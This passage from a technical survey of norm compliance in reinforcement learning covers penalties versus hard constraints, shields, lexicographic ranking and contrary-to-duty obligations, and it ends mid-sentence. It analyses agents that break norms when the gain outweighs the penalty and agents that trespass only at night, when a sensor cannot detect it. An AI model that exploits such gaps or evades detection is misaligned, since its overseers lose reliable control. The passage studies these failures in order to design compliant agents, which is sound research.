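The agent keeps the actions with the highest capped value and, from these, takes the one with the highest task value. Suppose a self-driving car is at a junction, and turning left leads it onto a forbidden private road two steps later. With a penalty of −1 and a discount factor of 0.9, its values might be:

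| Action | Norm value $Q_N$ | Capped at 0 | Capped at −1 | Task value $Q_x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | −0.81 | −0.81 | −1 | 60 |
| straight on | 0 | 0 | −1 | 45 |
| right | 0 | 0 | −1 | 30 |

With a threshold of 0, the car rules out the left turn and drives straight on. With a threshold of −1, the three actions tie on the norm and the car turns left. Neufeld uses a threshold of 0. Norm values are never positive, so capping them at 0 has no effect and the ranking is strict.

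Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are best for the norm. A policy's norm value is a discounted sum in which every term is either zero or the penalty, so changing the penalty from −1 to −500 multiplies every policy's value by 500. Policies with norm values of 0, −0.81 and −1.54 would then have values of 0, −405 and −770. Multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so a policy that is best with one penalty is best with any other. The size does matter when the penalty and the task points are combined in a single reward, because the task points don't grow with the penalty.

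The theorem removes the need to guess the size of the penalty only if the agent ranks its objectives. Neufeld also tests an agent that adds the two values, $Q_x + wQ_N$. If the penalty is half as large, $w$ has to be twice as large to have the same effect, so the designer has to guess the weight instead. Neufeld cites a proof by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that a sufficient weight exists, provided some policy is best for the norm from every state. In Neufeld's Pac-Man test, the ranking agent and the weighted agent learned the same policy.

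Ranked objectives are also difficult to use with neural networks. Two equally compliant actions almost never get exactly equal estimates, so under a strict comparison, small errors in the norm values would decide most choices and the task would have little influence. Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined norm-guided learning with deep learning methods designed for ranked objectives. His agents played Pac-Man well while following the norms in a simplified maze, but not in a more complex one.

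A single verdict of "forbidden" also gives the agent little information. Suppose an agent ought to do $a$ and, if it doesn't, ought to do $b$. If its options are $a$, $b$ and $c$, the prover derives that $b$ and $c$ are both forbidden, because doing either rules out $a$. The agent receives the same penalty for both, although only $b$ fulfils the contrary-to-duty obligation.

### Computing penalties from a ranking

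The 2025 version of normative restraining bolts gives each norm its own objective, which separates such cases. Neufeld and colleagues call a policy maximally compliant if it minimises the discounted number of violations of every norm at once. They prove that such a policy exists if every state has an action that is best for all the norms. When norms conflict, there may be no such action, and the designer has to rank the norms, with the task last.

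The program then works out penalties that enforce the ranking. Suppose that a merchant must reach the market before sundown and must also stay out of dangerous areas, and that the deadline ranks higher. Three policies are available:

| Policy | Missed deadlines | Dangerous areas entered | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 140 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 110 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 120 |

B ranks first. A and B both meet the deadline, and B enters fewer dangerous areas. Let $r_1$ be the penalty for missing the deadline and $r_2$ the penalty for entering a dangerous area. B beats A only if $110 - r_2 > 140 - 2r_2$, which means $r_2 > 30$. B beats C only if $110 - r_2 > 120 - r_1$, which means $r_1 > r_2 + 10$. With $r_1 = 42$ and $r_2 = 31$, the totals are 78 for A, 79 for B and 78 for C. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the smallest values that satisfy such inequalities, finds these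 penalties automatically.

In a real problem, the policies aren't listed in advance, so the program has to find the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of penalties. Convex hull value iteration does this by working through the states much as ordinary planning methods do. For each action, it stores every combination of task return and violations that could be best for some penalties, rather than a single best value.

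These sets can become very large. Ten states with four actions each already allow more than a million policies. According to Neufeld and colleagues, finding the penalties for two norms in the small merchant game used up to 256 gigabytes of memory, and the calculation would be infeasible for Pac-Man.

The designer therefore supplies an order of importance, and the program turns it into penalties. The merchant acts on a weighted sum, unlike a strictly ranked agent, so the penalties are only right for the task they were calculated for. If the price of wood changes, somebody has to recalculate them.

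### The car that stays in its garage

A strict ranking can make an agent useless in an uncertain world. Suppose a self-driving car's most important norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, while staying in the garage carries none. Under a strict ranking, the car stays parked, because no gain on the task can make up for any increase in risk. Schiehl noted this problem in 2023, and in 2026 Neufeld and colleagues made it a central objection to their own earlier method. They add that the car would ignore its less important norms for the same reason.

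The designer could relax the ranking by setting the threshold in lexicographic Q-learning slightly below zero. The car could then leave the garage as long as its expected violations stayed within the tolerance, much as it could under a small limit $d$. But the designer would have to choose the tolerance, and it is hard to know in advance how much risk the safest useful policy involves.

Neufeld and colleagues instead weaken the ranking itself. They give each policy a score:

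$$\zeta = E\left[\frac{G_0}{r_{\max}}\right] + \sum_{i=1}^{N} b^{\,w(i)} \cdot E\left[\frac{maxViol - viol_i}{maxViol}\right]$$

The first term is the expected return as a share of the highest possible. In the sum, $viol_i$ is the number of times the agent violates norm $i$ and $maxViol$ is the largest number possible, so each fraction is 1 for perfect compliance and 0 for the worst possible compliance. The rank $w(i)$ is a whole number that is higher for more important norms, and two norms can share a rank. The base $b$ determines how much more each rank counts than the one below.

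Suppose a trip would earn the car its full task reward but has a one in 1,000 chance of a collision. With $b = 10$ and a single norm of rank 1, making the trip scores $1 + 10 \times 0.999 = 10.99$ and staying in the garage scores $0 + 10 \times 1 = 10$, so the car should go. At $b = 1{,}000$ the two scores are equal, and at any higher base the car should stay in the garage.

The base has a similar effect between norms. Suppose one policy complies with the more important norm 99% of the time and with the lesser one 20% of the time, while another complies 98% and 90% of the time. With $b = 10$, the norms contribute $99 + 2 = 101$ to the first policy's score and $98 + 9 = 107$ to the second's, so the second scores higher if both do equally well on the task. With $b = 100$, the contributions are 9,920 and 9,890, and the first policy scores higher despite neglecting the lesser norm. As $b$ grows,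 the score approaches a strict ranking.

The score only compares policies that already exist, so Neufeld and colleagues search for penalties that produce a good policy. Their software tries 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 points, using earlier results to choose the next combination. For each one, it trains five agents, lets each play 1,000 games and calculates the score with $b = 10$. The convex hull method looks for the smallest penalties that work. In the merchant game, the search found different penalties from that method, but the agent learned the same policy.

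The search saves memory but takes more time. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core, so a set of norms that needs such long training takes about 2,500 core-hours to tune. The designer can then try other values of $b$ without retraining, because the program can recalculate the scores from the recorded games. When Neufeld and colleagues did this for two conflicting norms, a higher $b$ slightly improved compliance with the more important norm but made compliance with the other much worse.

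The base $b$ also sets a trade-off between compliance and task return. At $b = 10$, complying fully with a norm of rank 1 counts ten times as much as the highest possible task return. The base is easier to set than a penalty in points because it doesn't depend on how the task reward is scaled, and the designer can use the same value for many tasks. But the score only reflects violations that occur in the test games. With 5,000 games for each combination of penalties, a collision that happens once in 10,000 games would be absent from the test games about 60% of the time, and the policy would then score as if it were perfectly safe.

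## Whether an agent will pay the penalty and break the norm

Critics of penalties object that an agent will break a norm whenever it gains more from the violation than it loses to the penalty. Supporters reply that a large enough penalty works like a ban. Both can be right, because a penalty works like a ban only above a certain threshold.

### The penalty threshold

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected task return of a policy $\pi$ and $V(\pi)$ its expected discounted number of violations. With a penalty of $p$ per violation, the agent maximizes $J(\pi) - pV(\pi)$. Suppose that some policies never break the norm, and let $\pi_0$ be the one with the highest return. Its score is $J(\pi_0)$ however large the penalty, so it beats every violating policy when

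$$p > p^* = \max_{\pi:\,V(\pi)>0} \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{V(\pi)}$$

The numerator is the extra return from breaking the norm, and the denominator is the number of violations needed to get it. For the merchant on the miniature map, the ratio is $67.67 / 0.6561 = 103.14$.

The threshold is finite in any finite problem. An agent that maximizes a single reward never needs to randomize, so we only need to compare policies that choose one fixed action in each state. There are finitely many of these, so the largest ratio is finite. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for systems that may have infinitely many states, provided that nothing is random and that failure follows within a bounded time once it is unavoidable. The paper also shows that a larger penalty never makes the best policy worse, since an agent that never fails never incurs it.

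Whether the agent complies also depends on how the penalty grows with the violation. Suppose a car gains 1 point for each km/h above the speed limit and loses $\rho$ times the square of the excess. It does best at $1/(2\rho)$ km/h above the limit, which is 5 km/h when $\rho$ is 0.1 and 0.5 km/h when $\rho$ is 1. However large $\rho$ is, the car speeds a little, because the penalty for a tiny excess is smaller than the gain. If the car loses $\rho$ points per km/h instead, it keeps to the limit once $\rho$ exceeds 1. Belouadah and colleagues note that smooth penalties typically match a constraint only as they grow without limit. A fixed penalty per violation avoids this problem, because even the smallest violation incurs the full amount.

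### Why designers rarely know the threshold

To calculate $p^*$, a designer needs the returns of the best compliant policy and of the violating policies that compete with it, so she would have to solve the problem she is training the agent to solve. Ramirez and colleagues add that a penalty has meaning only relative to the task reward and the other penalties, which may be in different units. With several norms, she has to choose all the penalties together.

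However, she doesn't need the exact threshold, only a number that is certainly above it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) describes how to find one when an unsafe action leads within $H$ steps to a state where the agent stays forever and loses $C$ points at every step. Let the ordinary reward per step lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. At best, the unsafe action earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$ forever. At worst, a safe action earns $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe action is therefore better whenever

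$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty $C$ has to exceed 1.9 if the unsafe state is at most 10 steps away, and 193 if it is at most 50 steps away.

According to *ROSARL* (2023), a penalty that is too small may produce agents that reach unsafe states, while one that is too large makes training take longer. *ROSARL* proposes the "Minmax penalty", the smallest penalty that makes the best policy minimize the chance of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the task reward. An agent can learn this penalty along with its task.

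The threshold also moves from one environment to another, as Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, found with simulated commercial buildings. Their controllers heat and cool each building as cheaply as they can while keeping every zone within a comfortable range of temperatures. One controller considers only settings that its model predicts will stay within the range. The others may choose any setting but pay a penalty for each degree outside it. The score combines discomfort, energy cost and carbon emissions, and lower is better:

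| Controller | Score in 30 training scenarios | Score in 48 new buildings |
|---|---|---|
| hard constraint | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| penalty of 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| penalty of 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| penalty of 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| penalty of 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

A designer who tuned the penalty on the training scenarios would choose 10,000. In the new buildings, this penalty did 3.9% worse than the hard constraint on average and 11.6% worse in Phoenix, because the threshold there was higher. A penalty of 100,000 worked everywhere, but it made the agent behave exactly as it did under the hard constraint. The hard constraint needed no penalty, though it did need a model that predicts temperatures.

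### The trip past private land

So far some policy has always complied with certainty. Suppose now that a self-driving car can make a trip worth 20 points by a long route, which carries a 1% risk of entering private land by accident. A shortcut through the land makes the trip worth 26. The car can also stay at home, which is worth nothing. With a penalty of $p$ for entering the land, the long route scores $20 - 0.01p$ and the shortcut $26 - p$:

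| Penalty | Long route | Shortcut | Stay at home | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.95 | 21 | 0 | shortcut |
| 100 | 19 | −74 | 0 | long route |
| 2,500 | −5 | −2,474 | 0 | stay at home |

The agent prefers the long route to the shortcut when $0.99p > 6$, so the penalty $p$ must exceed about 6.06. It prefers the long route to staying at home when $0.01p < 20$, so the penalty must also be below 2,000. This range is wide, so a rough guess of 100 is good enough.

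A penalty above 2,000 makes the car useless, because the car stays in its garage for the same reason a strictly ranked agent does. An agent trained with the Minmax penalty would also stay at home, because that minimizes the chance of entering the land. *RLVP* (2026) reports an extreme version of this in training experiments, in which agents with a penalty but no reward for the outcome failed at their task in every run.

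Now suppose that on some days the shortcut gains 3,000 points instead of 6, perhaps because the passenger is about to miss an important flight. On those days the long route beats the shortcut only if the penalty is above about 3,030, and it beats staying at home only if the penalty is below 2,000. No penalty meets both conditions, so the car won't take the long route on those days even if they have their own penalty. It trespasses if the penalty is below 3,020 and stays at home if it is higher.

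A limit on expected violations has the same problem. Suppose the owner allows an average of 0.01 entries per trip on the special days. The car can take the long route every time and earn 20 points a day. Or it can stay at home on 99 of every 100 such days and take the shortcut on the other, which also averages 0.01 entries but earns 30.2 points a day. A method that maximizes return within the limit would therefore choose the second policy.

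An absolute block on any action that might lead onto the land would keep the car at home, because it would rule out the long route as well as the shortcut. A probabilistic shield that blocks actions with a risk above 5% would allow the long route and block the shortcut, even when the shortcut gains 3,000. Any threshold from 1% to just under 100% gives this result. The owner still has to choose the threshold, and at 0.5% the car would never leave home. Jansen and colleagues' shield, which compares each action with the safest one, would also keep the car at home, since staying there has no risk. The advantage of a risk threshold is that the owner can set it without knowing how much the car might gain by trespassing.

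Penalties can also handle the special days if the owner changes the norm from a ban on being on the land to a ban on choosing a route through it. The long route then breaks no norm, and any penalty above 3,000 makes the car take it every day. But the car no longer has a reason to drive carefully near the boundary, so the owner might add a small penalty for accidental entry.

### Undetected and delayed violations

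The agent responds to the expected penalty, which is the written penalty multiplied by the detection rate. If a sensor detects only half of the car's entries onto private land, a penalty of 100 counts as 50 on average, and both ends of the workable range for the written penalty double, to about 12.1 and 4,000. A designer who knows the detection rate can compensate by dividing the intended penalty by it.

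Increasing the penalty to make up for the average detection rate fails if the agent can tell when it will escape detection. Suppose the sensor detects every entry by day and none at night. The car learns separate values for day and night, and at night the expected penalty is zero, however large the written one is. A larger penalty would only make the car more cautious by day. A block that relied on the same sensor would also fail at night.

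Delay also shrinks a penalty. At a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 100 due in 50 steps counts as $100 \times 0.95^{50}$, or about 7.7. An agent that can gain 10 points immediately will therefore break the norm, although the penalty is ten times the gain. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed about 130, or about 16.5 at a discount factor of 0.99. Massiani and colleagues show that the penalty needed to guarantee safety grows exponentially with the time to failure, so it can become extremely large for a short-sighted agent. The delay matters only if the gain comes first, because discounting shrinks both equally if the agent also receives its 10 points in 50 steps.

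Ending a run early can also reduce a penalty. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) analyses a scheme in which breaking a constraint raises the probability $\delta$ that the run ends. The scheme multiplies the robot's task reward by $1 - \delta$, but it also shrinks any penalty at that step, such as one for using too much power, by the same factor. Suppose a step earns 2 points for the task and loses 10 for power use, a total of −8. If the robot also breaks a constraint and $\delta$ rises to 0.9, the total becomes −0.8, so breaking the constraint improves it by 7.2 points.

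The paper's remedy is to reward the desired behaviour and use no negative rewards. For norms that apply all the time, this would again lead agents to stall to collect rewards for compliance.

### The SARC counterexample

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) presents a design for checking AI agents' actions against rules while the agents run. Its argument for keeping those rules out of the reward includes a proof that finite penalties can't in general replace hard constraints. This seems odd if a finite threshold always exists when some policy complies.

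In Besanson's example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth nothing and a risky one. The risky action gains $G$ points with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and breaks the rule with probability $\varepsilon$, which costs $M$ points. Its expected value is $(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon M$, which is positive whenever

$$\varepsilon < \frac{G}{G+M}$$

So for any penalty $M$, there is an $\varepsilon$ small enough that the agent prefers the risky action.

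Suppose $G$ is 100 and the designer sets $M$ at 10,000. Besanson can choose an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5%, which makes the risky action worth $99.5 - 50 = 49.5$. For this $\varepsilon$, the agent chooses the safe action once the penalty exceeds $(1-\varepsilon)G/\varepsilon$, or 19,900. A penalty of 20,000, for example, makes the risky action worth −0.5. Besanson could reply with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1%, and the designer with a penalty above 99,900, so the agent's choice depends on which of them chooses last.

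In any particular environment $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number, so a sufficient penalty exists. The example therefore doesn't establish Besanson's proposition that in some settings no finite penalty can guarantee compliance. It shows that the penalty needed grows without limit as violations become rarer, so no single penalty works in every environment. This is a problem for a designer who has to set the penalty before she knows how rare violations are, or who wants to use the same penalty in many environments.

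Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove a result of the same form in *The Weakest Link*. They train small language models to reason like larger ones, under a constraint that must hold at every point in the reasoning. They show that no constant weight on the cost gives the right policy for every combination of rewards and costs. Their method still enforces the constraint with a penalty, which starts as soon as the model breaks it and continues to the end. They prove that as this penalty grows without limit, the best policy satisfies the constraint with certainty.

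Besanson prefers a separate cost with a limit of zero, which forbids the risky action whatever $G$ and $\varepsilon$ are. In the trip past private land, the same limit would forbid the long route. The limit also doesn't help an agent that has never seen a violation. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and the agent tries the risky action 100,000 times in training, there is about a 90% chance that it never breaks the rule. It would then estimate the cost as zero, and a method that relied on this estimate would allow the action. A shield could block the action from the start, but only if its designer knew the violation was possible and included it in the model.

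### When training departs from the threshold

A penalty above the threshold makes the best possible policy comply, but training may not find that policy. Chen and colleagues also trained building controllers with proximal policy optimisation, one of them with a fixed penalty for discomfort that they estimated at about 3.9 times the threshold. After 3 million steps, this controller still caused about 13 times as much discomfort as one with a Lagrangian penalty, which had by then risen to 50 times the fixed penalty in one run and 61 times in the other. The fixed-penalty controller also caused about 160 times as much discomfort as a third controller, whose settings a separate program adjusted to the nearest ones it predicted would be comfortable. Chen and colleagues suspect that the fixed penalty was hard to learn from because all the zones in a building shared one reward, so a violation in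 one zone barely changed the total. Each controller had only two runs of this length, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the fixed penalty clearly failed although it was large enough in theory.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained an agent to reach a goal worth 1 point on a 10 by 10 grid. A fifth of the cells were lava, and stepping on one subtracted a fixed penalty. They tried nine penalties from 0 to 1 point, and the smallest above zero, 0.01, reduced visits to lava almost to the minimum.

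This happened because of how the agent learned. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method common in training language models, compares several attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that all eight attempts in a group reach the goal and two of them step on lava once:

| Lava weight | Score without lava | Score with lava | Standardized score without lava | Standardized score with lava |
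|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

The agent learns from the standardized scores, which are the same for both weights. When every attempt in a group reaches the goal, the attempts differ only in their lava penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that difference to the same size whatever the weight. When only some reach the goal, the goal reward accounts for most of the standard deviation, so a small weight has little effect.

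Girgis and colleagues also standardized the reward and the lava cost separately and applied the weights afterwards. Visits to lava then fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often. They prefer this version because the weights have the effect a designer would expect. But a small weight now leaves more violations, which is a drawback for someone who wants a norm obeyed.

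The sweep doesn't show that small penalties are enough in general, because the agent lost little by avoiding lava. It had 80 steps and was never more than 18 moves from the goal, so it could usually walk around the lava and still earn its point. The threshold was probably close to zero in most layouts. The comparison between the two versions is more informative, because they had the same written weights but different rates of violation. A designer who calculated the threshold exactly would still have to check how the learning algorithm handles the penalty.

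### What would settle the dispute

The threshold can be proved to exist, but how often a fixed penalty works in practice is an empirical question that existing experiments have only partly tested. A better test would use a problem small enough for the threshold to be calculated, such as the merchant's map. Researchers could train agents with penalties at half, twice and 100 times the threshold, using several learning algorithms. They could then raise the price of wood, or add a rare and very profitable chance to break the norm, and retrain the agents without changing the penalties. Agents with shields or limits on violations would face the same changes.

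If a penalty of 100 times the threshold prevented violations after such changes and the agents still did their task, the objection that designers can't find the right number would be much weaker. It would be much stronger if the agents broke the norm or stopped doing the task. Chen and colleagues came closest to this test when they moved their controllers to new buildings, but they used one simulator and didn't retrain the controllers there.

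No experiment can decide whether the owner wants the norm to hold however much the car could gain by breaking it. Suppose that driving over the private land does 500 points' worth of damage and the shortcut gains 3,000. An owner who sees the norm as a way of accounting for the damage should set the penalty at 500 and let the car take the shortcut. Chen and colleagues found a similar result when they recalculated their scores with much less weight on comfort. A controller with a suitable penalty then did up to 28% better than the one with the hard constraint, because it let the temperature drift when the comfort wasn't worth keeping it in range. But an owner who thinks the car has no right to be on the land doesn't want it to weigh the damage against the gain at all. If she uses a penalty anyway, she has to set it above the largest gain the car could ever get from trespassing, which she can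 only guess.

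## What happens when every available action breaks a norm

A large enough penalty and a block on forbidden actions produce the same behaviour as long as the agent has an action that breaks no norm. But in a normative deadlock, every available action breaks some norm, as when a self-driving car is stuck between a one-way street and a private road. The agent still has to act, and some violations are worse than others.

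The clearest test is the "pacifist" merchant, which must stay out of dangerous areas and negotiate if attacked in one. It can't avoid the first dangerous area on its way to the market, and when it is attacked there it is in a deadlock, because just being there breaks the ban. It should negotiate by giving up its goods, and then go around the second area.

### A formula that is already false

In temporal logic, the ban on dangerous areas becomes $\Box\lnot\text{danger}$, "never in danger". Once the merchant enters the unavoidable dangerous area, every journey it can still make violates this formula. A method that only tries to satisfy the formula therefore has no basis for choosing among these journeys.

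Adding the duty to negotiate doesn't help. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) distinguishes two ways to combine a ban and a contrary-to-duty obligation into one formula, an analysis first published by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni in 2022.

Under full compliance, the formula is true only for journeys that break no norm. The duty to negotiate never applies on these journeys, so the formula is equivalent to the ban alone, and the merchant can satisfy it only by never leaving the region around its home.

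Under weak compliance, the formula also holds for journeys where the merchant makes up for each violation by negotiating. If the ban doesn't interact with other norms, it then has no effect, and the formula is equivalent to the duty to negotiate alone. On its best journey, the merchant goes through both dangerous areas and gives up its goods in each. Neufeld worked out both journeys by hand and did not train an agent.

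Philosophers illustrate this problem with the norms "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently". Killing gently follows the second norm but is still wrong because it breaks the first.

A formula only separates journeys that satisfy it from those that don't, but the merchant's norms require a finer ranking. Staying out of danger is best, entering and negotiating is worse, and entering and fighting is worse still. Fewer entries are also better than more. A designer who knew the map could write "enter at most one dangerous area, and negotiate there". But no journey would satisfy this formula on a map with two unavoidable dangerous areas, and on a map with none it would allow a needless entry. Neufeld suggested that a system of formulas, for ideal and less than ideal behaviour, might work, but knew of no such method for reinforcement learning.

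The analysis also includes a proof that no formula can express an obligation itself. Suppose that a formula $F$ meant "drivers must stop at red lights" and was true of exactly those journeys that comply with the norm. Its negation would then mean "drivers need not stop at red lights", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so the negation would be true of every journey, including one on which the driver stops at every red light. $F$ would also be true of that journey, which is a contradiction. A formula can therefore only describe the journeys that comply with a norm or the ones that violate it, as the violation specifications in restraining bolts do.

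### Exceptions and direct conflicts

Temporal logic handles exceptions better. If one norm forbids the merchant to take wood and another permits it when the merchant is carrying none, the designer can combine them into "do not take wood while carrying wood". If two norms require opposite things and one has priority, she can add "unless the other applies" to the weaker one.

Neufeld gives an algorithm for this rewriting. It uses the theorem prover to check every combination of labels for those in which the agent breaks a norm, then builds a formula that excludes them. The running time grows exponentially with the size of the set of norms, but the algorithm has to run only once, before training. In a version worked out by hand, an environmentally friendly merchant with such a formula correctly picked up one piece of wood.

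Many methods based on temporal logic label only states, not actions, so their formulas have to describe felling a tree as "at a tree now, at loose wood next". Suppose a merchant already carrying wood stands at a tree, next to a cell containing loose wood. Walking into that cell fits the description of felling, so the formula forbids it even though the merchant cuts nothing down.

A contrary-to-duty obligation is easy to mistake for an exception. A standard puzzle has three rules about a cottage: it must not have a fence; if it has one, the fence must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, it may have a fence. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, point out that the second rule does not mean "a fence is fine if it is white". A white fence inland is still a violation, though a lesser one, while a fence by the sea violates nothing and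 can be any colour. A designer who wrote the second rule as an exception would lose much of the original ban, just as the weak-compliance formula loses the ban on dangerous areas.

### Shields with nothing left to allow

A classical shield cannot help the merchant even at the start of its journey. Every route to the market leads into the unavoidable area, so the merchant's home is outside the winning region, and the program that builds the shield reports that no shield exists.

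A probabilistic shield still permits some action, but the norms don't determine which one. When the merchant is attacked in the unavoidable area, it has already broken the ban, so every action has a risk of 1. The shield of Jansen and colleagues therefore allows every action, and Pranger and Könighofer's shield can't single out a least risky one. The merchant may fight under either shield, and will if fighting earns more reward.

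A designer could improve on this by resetting the shield after each violation, as restraining bolts do, so that it could then keep the merchant out of the avoidable area. She could add another shield for the duty to negotiate and use it alone whenever the ban is already broken. This should produce the right journey, but only because she has decided by hand which rule to drop and when. With ten norms, she would have 45 pairs to consider.

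The difficulty comes from treating the norms as one all-or-nothing constraint, not from temporal logic itself. Neufeld reports that Kasenberg and Scheutz wrote each norm as a separate temporal formula with its own weight, so their agent could suspend the less important of two conflicting norms. Their method needs a complete model of the environment and doesn't cover contrary-to-duty obligations. Normative restraining bolts, which also use one formula per norm, do cover them.

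### The merchant that fights

Keeping the norms out of the task reward is not enough. In 2024, Neufeld trained the pacifist merchant with norm-guided reinforcement learning and a flat penalty of −1. The merchant went around the area it could avoid but fought the bandits in the one it couldn't.

The merchant breaks the ban whatever it does there, and it receives the same −1 for breaking two norms as for breaking one, so fighting and giving up its goods have equal norm values. It fights because it earns more by keeping its goods.

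Larger penalties for worse violations would break the tie. Neufeld considers graded penalties reasonable for simple cases, but warns that they bring back the problem of choosing their sizes. When the norms rank above the task, a single penalty can be any size, but with two penalties the ratio between them matters.

Suppose the penalty is $p_1$ for entering a dangerous area and $p_2$ for failing to negotiate. The shorter route passes through one dangerous area, but the merchant arrives there with no goods and can't negotiate. The longer route passes through two, and the merchant can negotiate in both. Ignoring discounting, the total penalty is $p_1 + p_2$ on the shorter route and $2p_1$ on the longer one, so the merchant takes the shorter route if $p_2 < p_1$ and the longer one if $p_2 > p_1$. The designer can't determine from the two norms alone which route is right.

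### Counting violations

Neufeld's solution is to keep the flat penalty and also record how many violations each action causes at that step, $VC(s,a)$. This takes no extra runs of the prover, which already derives the violations when it checks the action. The agent then chooses in three steps:

1. It keeps the actions with the highest norm value $Q_N(s,a)$.
2. From these, it keeps the actions with the lowest violation count $VC(s,a)$.
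3. From these, it takes the action with the highest task value $Q_x(s,a)$, choosing at random if several tie.

Suppose that bandits are attacking the merchant, and that it can leave the area one step after it fights or unloads its goods. An attempt to escape fails and costs an extra step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and made-up task values, the choice might look like this:

| Action | Norm value | Violations now | Task value |
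|---|---|---|---|
| fight | −1.9 | 2 | 180 |
| unload | −1.9 | 1 | 90 |
| try to escape | −2.71 | 2 | 170 |

The merchant first rules out trying to escape, which would keep it in danger for longer. It then chooses unloading over fighting, whatever the task values, because unloading breaks one norm and fighting breaks two. Without counting violations, it would fight for the 180 points. In the experiment, the merchant that counted violations gave up its goods in the area it could not avoid and went around the other.

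Neufeld proves that this policy minimizes

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\big(1 - compl(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

where $compl(s,a)$ is 1 if the action breaks no norm and 0 otherwise. The proof is short. The agent receives −1 at exactly the steps where $1 - compl$ equals 1, so the highest norm value corresponds to the lowest expected sum. The agent only ever chooses among actions with the highest norm value, so neither the count nor the task can raise the sum.

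The formula counts steps on which the agent breaks at least one norm, although Neufeld describes it as the total number of violations. So an agent would break five norms in one step rather than break one norm on each of two steps.

### The supervisor on the same map

The normative supervisor's lesser-evil rule, which favours the action that conflicts with the fewest norms, also makes the merchant give up its goods. Neufeld proves that the supervisor, with its revised definition of a violation, offers exactly the actions with the fewest violations. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni had already shown in 2022 that a supervisor could make a trained merchant behave correctly on the whole map.

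The methods differ when a violation now would prevent others later. Neufeld tested the agent with violation counting on a map with four dangerous areas. After crossing one area it can't avoid, the merchant can either enter a second and then have a clear path to the market, or go around it and have to cross two more. The merchant chose to enter the second area and gave up its goods in both, so it crossed two dangerous areas in all. A supervisor that checks only the present step would have kept it out of the second area and led it to cross three in all. This is why the algorithm compares norm values before it counts violations.

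Discounting limits the agent's foresight by making later violations count for less. If the two later areas are three and six steps beyond the voluntary one, they count as $0.9^3 + 0.9^6 = 1.26$ entries, so entering now is better. If they are six and ten steps beyond it, they count as only 0.88, so the agent would go around and break the ban more often in the end.

Using the violation count only to break ties can make the agent violate a contrary-to-duty obligation when fulfilling it takes longer than ignoring it. Suppose that handing over the goods took two steps and fighting took one. Negotiating would keep the merchant in danger for an extra step, so its norm value would be −2.71 against −1.9 for fighting, and the agent would discard negotiation before comparing violation counts. The method is also as hard to use with neural networks as any strict ranking, because it relies on exact ties.

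Neufeld proposes a reporting module that lets an owner check what happened. Whenever the agent chooses an action with at least one violation, the module reruns the prover and records the number of violations for every alternative. For the merchant that fought, the report would show that unloading its goods was the lesser violation.

### Norms of unequal importance

Counting violations treats them all as equally bad, and the result also depends on how the designer divides up the norms. If she splits one traffic rule into three, breaking it may count three times. Priorities between rules settle a conflict in which one rule requires an action and another forbids it, but not one that arises only from the circumstances. In a dilemma that goes back to Plato, a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child has to go to hospital. The obligations don't contradict each other, but she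 can't fulfil both. Either choice breaks one norm, so counting violations gives no reason to prefer either. Neufeld leaves such cases to future work on weighted violations.

When every available action breaks a norm, Hatschka and colleagues use a supervisor that treats each norm as a weak constraint, which a solver may break for a penalty. Each constraint has a level and a weight. The solver first minimizes the total weight of the broken constraints at the highest level, then at the next level down. In one example, a woman's obligation to a child is at level 3 and her obligation to attend a dinner is at level 2, so she goes to the hospital for the child.

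The designer only has to state which obligations outrank which, and the procedure assigns the levels. It gives the lowest level to obligations that outrank nothing, sets these aside, gives the next level to those that now outrank nothing, and continues until every obligation has a level. Weights let several lesser obligations together count as much as a larger one, which a strict ranking doesn't allow. For example, if keeping three small promises is as important as keeping one large one, each small promise gets a weight of 1 and the large one a weight of 3, all at the same level.

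They tested the supervisor on a Pac-Man that must never eat the blue ghost and must not eat the orange one unless it has already eaten a ghost. The ban on eating the blue ghost ranks higher, so a Pac-Man trapped between the two should eat the orange one. In 1,000 games it ate 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones. When the norms protected both ghosts equally, it ate 13 blue and 18 orange. Some of the 43 may have been permitted, since the ban on the orange ghost ends once Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, but the fall from 13 blue ghosts to 2 suggests that the ranking had the intended effect.

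The weak constraints apply to one step at a time, so this supervisor doesn't plan ahead either. The 2025 version of normative restraining bolts combines ranking with planning. Neufeld and colleagues tested it on a merchant whose deadline for reaching the market outranks its duty to stay out of dangerous areas. The merchant has three main options:

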